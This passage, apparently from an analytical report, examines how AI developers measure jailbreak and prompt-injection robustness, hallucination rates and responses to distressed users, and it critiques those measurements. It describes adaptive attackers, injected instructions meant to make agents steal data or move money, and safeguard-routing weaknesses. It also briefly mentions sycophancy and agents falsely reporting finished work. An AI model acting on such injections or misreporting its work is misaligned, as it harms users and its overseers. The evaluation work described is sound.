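| Subject of the attack | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
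|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The margins of error are at most about five percentage points either way, so chance can't explain gains of this size. OpenAI designed the prompts to beat models like Sol, so Sol's figures are weak evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users. Astra's weakest category is cybersecurity, where about one attack in twelve still got through and where OpenAI rates its abilities Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the launch, cited the cybersecurity result (91.5% against 59%) as evidence of stronger protection.

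A developer that trains a model against an attacker and then tests it with the same attacker may only be measuring resistance to the kinds of attacks used in training. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. It publishes only a combined figure for the two halves, but that figure still limits how badly Astra could have done on the unfamiliar half. Even if every failure on the cybersecurity prompts had come from that half, Astra would have refused about 83% of it, well above Sol's average of 59%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Astra trained on.

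OpenAI acknowledges that a general tendency to refuse may explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the Astra family. In biology, Astra's own score for avoiding needless refusals fell slightly, from 0.989 to 0.978, while its safety score on severe requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998. The outside index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common attack techniques, and a model must also keep answering harmless requests to score well.

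### Attackers that adapt

Real attackers change their prompts in response to the model's answers, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that probe the model over many turns and adjust their strategy. It based these attackers on its own red-teaming, kept them out of training, and describes them as "quite different" from the attackers it did train against. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence than the fixed set provides.

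Anthropic has a comparable test for hacking. The attacker is a language model with no harmlessness training that can call the model under test up to 400 times. An attack succeeds only if an automated check confirms that the attacker achieved something concrete in a sealed environment. Fable 5.1, tested with its safeguards on, was about as robust as Fable 5.

Anthropic tests resistance to prompt injection with Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan recently built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic published results for both versions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. Probes are an extra safeguard that checks outside material for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

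| Model (with extended thinking) | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The models did not change between the two tests. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it was the least robust of the four models against the stronger one. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 rose sixfold, and the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

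Anthropic cautions that both versions of Shade have advantages that real attackers usually lack. Gray Swan trained them on the same scenarios it tests with, and a real attacker who made 200 attempts would risk being noticed many times. The absolute rates are therefore probably much higher than anything users face, but the jump in rates between the two versions is still a good reason to distrust a low score on its own. Anthropic similarly warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security", and it cites a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues on how stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and injections.

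### One attempt or fifteen

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate means little unless you know how many attempts it covers. In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI counts a model as successful over n attempts only if it resists all of them. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark similarly reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that people submitted to its public competitions, choosing ones that worked on many models. The injected instructions are meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money without permission. OpenAI reports that, on 1,810 of these attacks, the estimated chance of success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

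If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the chance per attempt can be recovered from P:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

With n = 15, Astra's 8.5% is about 0.6% per attempt, and Sol's 27.0% is about 2.1%. The same result for Astra can therefore appear as "resists 99.4% of attacks" or as "falls to about one attacker in twelve". Over 100 attempts, the formula would give an attacker a 45% chance against Astra and an 88% chance against Sol. For a mass email, the rate per attempt is more useful. An attacker who sends an injection of this quality to 1,000 inboxes should expect about six successes against Astra and about 21 against Sol, if the agents are all in similar situations.

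Treating attempts as independent is only an approximation, because some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90. The average success rate is 5% per attempt, so the formula predicts a 54% chance of success within 15 attempts. The true figure is 10%, because after 15 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the 10 weak ones and none of the others.

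Anthropic's results on the benchmark show a milder version of this. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 15 attempts would be about 5.8%, but the measured rate was 4.8%. For Fable 5, the single-attempt rate of 0.6% would give about 8.6% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 6.5%. Astra's real rate on a single attempt is therefore probably a little above 0.6%. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts can be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and the formula would then understate the risk.

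OpenAI's own test of indirect injection uses a different measure, the average share of attacks that the model resists. Astra resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% for Sol, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the estimated failure rate per attempt fell only about three and a half times. One likely reason for the difference is that the internal test uses GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. The outside benchmark is probably the better guide to attacks by people outside OpenAI.

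Neither company's figure establishes which company has the most robust model. Two days before Astra's launch, Anthropic reported that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts only 1.0% of the time, on a nearly identical set of 1,804 attacks. OpenAI called Astra its "most robust model to date" in comparison with its own earlier models.

### The model alone and the model with its safeguards

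Tests of the bare model show what training has achieved, but an attacker on a live product has to beat the whole system, including classifiers, monitoring and account checks. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. Without safeguards, Sol had refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in OpenAI's fixed set. The attacks were different, so the comparison is loose, but Sol's outside protections probably accounted for most of its resistance.

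OpenAI also tested Astra together with its safeguards. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing and found no material decline in resistance, and systematic variations on known attacks produced no working exploits on its benchmark. Its searches for new attacks found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

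Safeguards sometimes interfere with each other. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic's cyber classifier, which guards against misuse by users, diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded against the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier could have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Still, the classifier sent most requests to a model that third parties could hijack more easily. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

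Anthropic tested browser agents running Fable 5.1 against prompt injection in 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts each. No attack succeeded with all injection safeguards on, and 2.64% of attempts succeeded with them off. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero successes in 1,100 attempts means the true rate with safeguards could still be as high as about 0.3%. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

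### Hours, requests and the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic also hired outsiders to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. Its testers reported 11 candidate breaks, but they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many forbidden tasks, and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

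Anthropic reviewed the 11 transcripts and concluded that one was permitted security work. In the other ten, it judged that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. Even so, four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, and a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without help from Fable 5.1. That is plausible for well-known flaws, but the testers still got the exploits they wanted, and whether that counts against Fable 5.1 depends on where Anthropic drew the line in its policy.

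Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and could not produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on only two of 200 questions, both dual-use.

Since jailbreaks vary so much, a count of them is not very informative. Anthropic's severity framework rates each one on four axes:

- **Capability gain**, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they could already do.
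- **Breadth**, or how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation**, or how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability**, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

A critical jailbreak would be easy to find and use, work on many tasks, and give the user a lot of extra ability. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1. Less severe jailbreaks may still exist, and the company says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. A severity rating can also go out of date, because a jailbreak becomes easier to find once somebody posts it online, and one that offers little on a weak model may offer a great deal on its successor.

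The axes help explain why FAR.AI measures cost and why OpenAI checks how much ability a model keeps after a jailbreak. If a jailbreak degrades the model so much that it can't write a working exploit, the attacker has gained little. StrongREJECT made the same point about useless answers. The companies don't yet have a common scale, but OpenAI says it is working on one with industry partners.

### What "most robust to date" can mean

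A robustness score measures how well a model resisted the attacks that people or programs tried, with the time, skill and access they had. For one person, 74 hours is about two working weeks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, describes a larger effort, a November contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and recorded 157,308 breaks, or about 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 of the participants broke a model, so a small test team could easily include nobody with the necessary skill.

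The developers can reasonably reply that they both test with attackers the model did not train against. OpenAI also gave its red-teamers access to Astra's chain of thought and to internal safeguard policies, which outsiders don't have. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on Astra's answers alone. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It keeps looking for new attacks after launch, and a 24-hour team investigates and fixes any problems found.

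This reply is most convincing for ordinary attackers, who have less information than the testers and risk losing their accounts. It is weaker for a patient attacker who needs to succeed only once. Fixing a known jailbreak is also little evidence of how many unknown ones remain. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter warns that attackers are improving, and the article reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

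The spread between current models shows that defensive work still makes a difference. On the tracker's injection test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Robustness doesn't necessarily carry over to the next model, though. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). On Gray Swan's tracker, single attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. If attempts were independent, 24 would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding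 at least once on the biological test.

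## Hallucination and factual accuracy as safety claims

Even without an attacker, a chatbot can harm its user by giving a false answer that sounds true. Developers call this a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a case where "a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

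Whether a new model "hallucinates less" depends on what the developer counts. Anthropic uses the term "input hallucinations" for those that contradict material the model has been given, such as an uploaded file. In its behavioural audit, Anthropic found significantly fewer of these in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier Claude models. But in the same system card, it reports that Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than its predecessor on a test of factual knowledge.

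### Ways of counting errors

For long answers, a developer can count the share of answers that contain at least one error (the response-level rate) or the share of individual factual claims that are wrong (the claim-level rate). If each claim has the same chance e of being wrong, and errors are independent of each other, an answer with k claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)^k

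If 2% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing a mistake. If the developer trains the model to write answers half as long, that chance falls to 18%, even though the error rate per claim is still 2%. Padding an answer with ten obviously true claims lowers the error rate per claim but leaves every original mistake in place.

When asked a short question with one right answer, a model can be right, be wrong or abstain (say that it doesn't know). *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis built around these three outcomes. Its headline index penalises wrong answers relative to abstentions. The test also has its own definition of hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers and abstentions.

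| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Response-level rate | answers with at least one error ÷ all answers |
| Claim-level rate | wrong claims ÷ all claims |
| Repeat rate | answers that repeat an error users had flagged ÷ all answers |
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions |
| Error rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions |
| Net score | (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions |
| Hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience | wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions) |

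### GPT-5's factual-error claims

In August 2025, OpenAI presented a lower rate of factual errors as a main selling point of GPT-5. According to *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the model's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. With reasoning switched on, they were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. OpenAI tested on anonymised prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with web search enabled.

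In the system card it published the same day, OpenAI gave two sets of figures for this comparison:

| Comparison | Reduction in wrong claims | Reduction in answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Fast GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 26% | 44% |
| Reasoning GPT-5 against o3 | 65% | 78% |

The launch post's 45% and 80% appear to be the figures in the right-hand column, rounded up. Those reductions were the larger ones and covered only major errors, but the post left out the word "major". The claim-level figures also include minor errors. There is a good case for focusing on major errors, since a slightly wrong date rarely hurts anyone, but someone who read only the post would reasonably have thought the figures covered errors of every size.

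All these figures are relative reductions. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gives the underlying rates for the fast model, with 9.6% of its claims incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's.

The grader was a language model with web access that extracted factual claims from each answer and checked them for major and minor errors. People who checked the same claims independently agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may be true, but because they disagreed on a quarter of the claims, the 9.6% figure could easily be somewhat too high or too low. The comparison between models is more reliable, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient with one model will usually be the same with the other.

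OpenAI also tested the reasoning models on LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about objects and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. The older model in the comparison, o3, was also the grader. It listed the claims in each answer, then checked them online in batches of ten. GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. A grader probably misses some of the mistakes it would make itself, so if anything the test may have undercounted o3's errors.

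OpenAI did not consistently classify GPT-5's reduced hallucination as a safety result. The launch post covered it under "More accurate answers to real-world queries", separate from the heading for safer responses, while the system card covered it in a chapter on safety challenges. IEEE Spectrum reported that at the press briefing, OpenAI's team presented GPT-5 as more trustworthy because it hallucinated less and more readily admitted the limits of its knowledge.

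### The test on flagged conversations

A year later, OpenAI used a different test for Astra. It collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. An answer could avoid the flagged error and still count as wrong. For example, if a user had complained about the wrong year for a treaty, Astra might give the right year but name the wrong country as a signatory.

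OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat errors that had been flagged. The gains were largest at the settings where the models answer fastest and reason least. Many people probably use chatbots at these settings, so the improvement may matter more in daily use than one that appears only after long reasoning.

As with the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI warns that the rates on this test are not production rates. The test includes only conversations in which a user said an earlier model had made an error.

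The selection also leaves out every error that no user noticed. People catch mistakes about their own town or profession far more readily than mistakes about a drug they have just been prescribed. Flagged conversations therefore probably include too few of the errors that do the most damage, the ones readers believe. OpenAI's test for GPT-5 avoided this weakness by sampling ordinary prompts and having a grader look for errors. The flagged set is the only test in the hallucination chapter of Astra's system card, so the chapter supports a claim that Astra is better than Sol on hard cases but gives no estimate of how often Astra is wrong.

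### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025), by a group mostly from OpenAI, offers an explanation of why hallucinations persist. It begins with pre-training and shows mathematically that a pre-trained model would make errors even if its training text contained none. Producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and a model can't learn to tell them apart where the facts follow no pattern.

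"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model has to have seen the date in its training text. Statisticians use the share of things that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. By this reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

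Later training could correct this by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests that developers compete on discourage that answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a chance p of being right therefore scores p on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher however small p is. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses will get about three right and state about 997 falsehoods, yet it will score higher than a model that always abstains.

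The group examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The 2025 review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Training on their ratings then rewards models for sounding sure.

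Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold t into the instructions of each test. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 50%, a mistake costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. (At 75% it costs 3 by this formula, though the paper prints 2.) They want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones that reward guessing.

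The mathematical argument is strongest for pre-trained models. The argument about benchmarks is based on incentives and assumes that developers train towards the scores they publish, which they don't have to do. OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, regardless of what public leaderboards measured. Benchmark scoring probably explains some of the guessing, but a company that wants its model to abstain can already train it to do so.

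### Abstention on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers. To illustrate the argument, OpenAI compared the SimpleQA results of two of its small reasoning models, GPT-5 thinking mini and the older o4-mini. The table adds three models from the GPT-5 system card, with abstention rates calculated by subtraction. None of the models had web access.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
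|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | about 5% | +15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | about 0% | +8 |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 11% | 31% | about 58% | −20 |

o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5 thinking mini because it answered nearly every question, but it got three out of four wrong. The newer model declined just over half the questions and made about a third as many errors. However, 54% of its answers were wrong (26 of every 48), so it was still poor at judging when to abstain.

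The error rate is no better as a single measure. GPT-5 thinking nano gets 31% of questions wrong and the much larger GPT-5 thinking gets 40% wrong, so the smaller model looks safer, even though it gets only 11% right. A model that always said "I don't know" would have an error rate of zero, just as a chatbot that refuses every request has a perfect harmless response rate.

### Mythos 5.1 and the reader who cannot check

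Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and allows no web search. Its net score was 0.57, meaning it gave 57 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions. It scored slightly below Mythos 5, though the difference was within the error bars, and above every other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

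On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, for a net score (right minus wrong) of 40. Model B gets 66 right and 28 wrong and abstains on 6, for a net score of 38. If B otherwise behaves like A, it answered 14 questions that A left alone and got 6 of them right, slightly less than half.

The net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. With other weights, the gap between the models changes:

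| Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60 | 66 |
| 1 point | 40 | 38 |
| 3 points | 0 | −18 |
| 9 points | −120 | −186 |

Model B is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than three quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true for a programmer who runs the suggested code and sees within seconds that it fails. For a patient asking whether two medicines are safe together, a wrong answer can do far more harm than a right one does good. Of the answers the patient receives, 25% of model A's and 30% of model B's are wrong, and nothing marks which ones.

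Abstaining has drawbacks too. A patient who gets "I don't know" may ask a pharmacist, but may also guess or find a worse answer on a forum. Still, A seems the safer model for a reader who can't check its answers, because admitting it doesn't know at least prompts the reader to look elsewhere. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5.1 is probably a little less safe than Mythos 5 for such a reader when it works without search, even though the two are level on net score.

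Independent work from November 2026 suggests that readers can't reliably spot a model's guesses by their tone. In the experiments in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged, meaning they expressed doubt, in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers with no hedge, 40.2% were wrong. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

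Some questions left out information the model needed, such as which person or event the user meant. The models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they stated their assumptions or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers. They hedged their wrong answers to these incomplete questions about as often as their wrong answers to complete ones. These percentages depend on how hard the questions were, so they don't carry over to everyday use. But hedging was only weakly linked to error, which makes a model's tone a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

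Web search should help with many such questions, and ChatGPT has it on by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API don't use browsing. Tests without search are therefore most relevant to software that other companies build on these models, where users may not know which model is answering or whether it searched the web.

### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test answers to medical questions, and Anthropic now uses it too. Anthropic describes it as 5,000 conversations with patients that a grader marks against more than 48,000 criteria written by experts. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations written by physicians, covering clinical consultations, documentation and research. OpenAI now recommends the newer version for comparing leading models because it thinks the differences between their scores on the original are close to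 being only noise.

Long answers tend to score higher on such tests because each extra paragraph may satisfy another criterion, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. OpenAI does not tell the models about the penalty.

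Astra scored 68.2 before the length adjustment. Its answers averaged 3,185 characters, 1,185 over the limit, which lowers its score by about 3.5 points to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's score drops from 64.1 to 60.5, so Astra leads by about four points with or without the adjustment. On the original HealthBench, the adjustment changes the ranking. The older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 to Astra's 56.9, but it wrote longer answers, and after the adjustment Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5.

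These are Astra's scores after OpenAI corrected them on 22 September. OpenAI's note doesn't include the old scores or explain what was misconfigured, so readers of the current card can't tell how large the error was or whether it had raised or lowered the scores.

Scores from different launches are also hard to compare. OpenAI reported 46.2% for GPT-5 on the harder HealthBench Hard at its launch. A year later, Astra scored 34.2% before adjustment for length and 36.6% after. Astra is very unlikely to be that much worse at medicine than GPT-5, and a change in how OpenAI runs or grades the test is a more plausible explanation. On HealthBench Professional, Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.1 before adjustment, well above Astra, and 62.1% after, slightly below. By OpenAI's formula, a 12-point penalty implies answers of roughly 6,100 characters, nearly twice the length of Astra's. But Anthropic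 used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, so a gap of a few points between the companies means little.

An answer can lose points for leaving out a useful question or communicating badly, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean 35% of the answers were dangerous, or even wrong. OpenAI describes the benchmark as a measure of both performance and safety, and the single score combines them. The rate at which a model gives advice that would injure someone would be a more direct measure of safety.

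### Whether accuracy belongs under safety

Developers report accuracy under different headings. Anthropic reports its factual-knowledge test in the alignment chapter of its system card and HealthBench under capabilities. OpenAI gives health and hallucinations a chapter each, but neither is among the seven points in Astra's safety overview.

One argument for counting accuracy as safety is that false answers can harm people who rely on them. A wrong dose or an invented filing deadline can do more damage than a rude or mildly disallowed answer, and far more people ask chatbots about their symptoms than about explosives. Another is that if an agent falsely reports that it has finished and tested something, the person supervising it can't correct the failure.

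One argument against counting accuracy as safety is that accuracy is part of ordinary product quality. Customers pay for right answers, so companies would pursue them even if they had no concern for safety, and scores tend to rise as models become more capable in general. If every gain in accuracy counted as safety, nearly every new model would be "safer" by definition. Accuracy can also help people do harm, since a model that makes fewer errors about chemistry is more useful to a poisoner as well as to a student.

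The objection is strong for a gain like Astra's on HealthBench Professional, which may come largely from better medical knowledge. It is weaker for abstention, because a model can gain knowledge without getting better at admitting what it doesn't know. OpenAI argues that recognizing limits can be easier for a small model, since one with no knowledge of Māori can simply say so, while one with a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Mythos 5.1, a new flagship, abstained less than its predecessor. If Kalai and colleagues are right about the incentives, commercial competition encourages guessing, so companies can't be relied on to improve abstention anyway. It is therefore more reasonable to describe a model as safer because it gives fewer wrong answers at a fixed level of knowledge than because it is more accurate.

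At least one state attorney general has treated a hallucination rate as a safety claim. In September 2024, Ken Paxton of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of under 0.001%. Paxton's office concluded that such figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine.

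A critical hallucination rate of 0.001% or lower is hard to establish. By the 3 ÷ n rule of thumb, a company would need to check 300,000 independent summaries and find no critical hallucinations to claim it with 95% confidence. The company would also have to define "critical", since a narrow enough definition can bring any rate close to zero.

Under the five-year settlement, Pieces must either explain what any such figure in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor. OpenAI's claims for GPT-5 would do fairly well by that standard if the system card counted as part of the advertisement, because the card explains the prompts, the grader and the difference between major and minor errors. The launch post, which far more people read, covers the prompts but not the grader or the difference between major and minor errors.

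## Users in distress: self-harm, emotional dependence and sycophancy

Some of the worst harm linked to chatbots, including deaths over which families have sued, involves users who were already struggling. This harm can occur even when no single answer is false or breaks a rule. For example, someone might tell a chatbot over an evening that they have lost their job and stopped seeing friends, then ask for help with a letter about who should have their cat and their savings. Each message is ordinary on its own, but together they may mean that the person is planning suicide, and a model would miss this warning sign if it only polished the letter.

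A test that grades one answer to one message can't detect this failure. It also can't detect emotional dependence, where someone turns to the chatbot in place of other people, or sycophancy, where a model flatters users and agrees with them whether or not they are right. A single warm reply to a lonely person is probably kind, but many such replies over time may keep that person from contacting friends.

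### Signs spread across conversations

According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), warning signs can also be spread across separate conversations, so that a later one looks harmless by itself. In May 2026 the company described a safeguard called safety summaries, in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses these notes for a limited time and only when there is a serious concern.

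OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. The gain across separate conversations was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. As with the 82% claimed for GPT-4, OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the size of these gains is unclear. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note that someone is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats them in later conversations.

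### How a dynamic test works

OpenAI's older wellbeing tests used long, fixed conversations. According to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), these were typically transcripts seeded with bad replies from past models. The new model wrote only the final reply, and only that reply was graded. Such a test shows whether a model can recover a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether the model would have let it go wrong.

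In a dynamic test, the conversation changes with the model's replies. *MindEval*, a framework for testing models in therapy conversations, works like this:

1. The testers write a detailed profile of a patient and give it to a language model, which plays that person.
2. The simulated patient and the model under test exchange messages for several turns, each responding to the other.
3. A third model judges the exchange.

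OpenAI's version follows the same plan, with simulated users designed to be both realistic and adversarial, and checks every reply against the company's policies. It covers self-harm (including suicide), "mental health" (conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania) and "emotional reliance" (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations).

OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later in September, scored about the same as their predecessors, so distressed users benefit only if they are talking to Astra, the flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that stayed within policy for four generations of the company's fast models.

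| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant. But over two releases, the rate of bad replies about self-harm rose from 24 per 1,000 to 87. Part of this increase may be noise, but scores on OpenAI's separate benchmark of hard self-harm prompts also fell, from 93.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant to about 88% for its two successors. A developer that checks only whether each model is significantly worse than the last can miss small declines that add up to a large one.

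The score is also a share of replies, so it doesn't show how many conversations include a bad one. Suppose each conversation contains ten replies and 8.7% of all replies break the policy, as with GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm. If the bad replies are all in conversations where every reply breaks the policy, about 9% of conversations are affected. If failures are independent, the share is 1 − 0.913^10, or about 60%. If no conversation has more than one bad reply, it is 87%. For someone in crisis, one bad reply could outweigh nine good ones, so a rate per conversation would also help.

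The prepared test conversations are deliberately harder than ordinary ones. When OpenAI tried GPT-5.5 Instant on live users before launch, it saw no increase in undesirable responses on these subjects, and it promised to investigate why this result disagreed with the prepared tests. Similarly, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the prepared emotional reliance test but better in live use, with high statistical confidence. Live trials show how people actually use a model, but bad replies are so rare that a small trial may contain hardly any.

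OpenAI runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting it offers for each model, because most people use ChatGPT that way. This is sensible, since a model's score after long reasoning would be a poor guide to the quick replies most users get.

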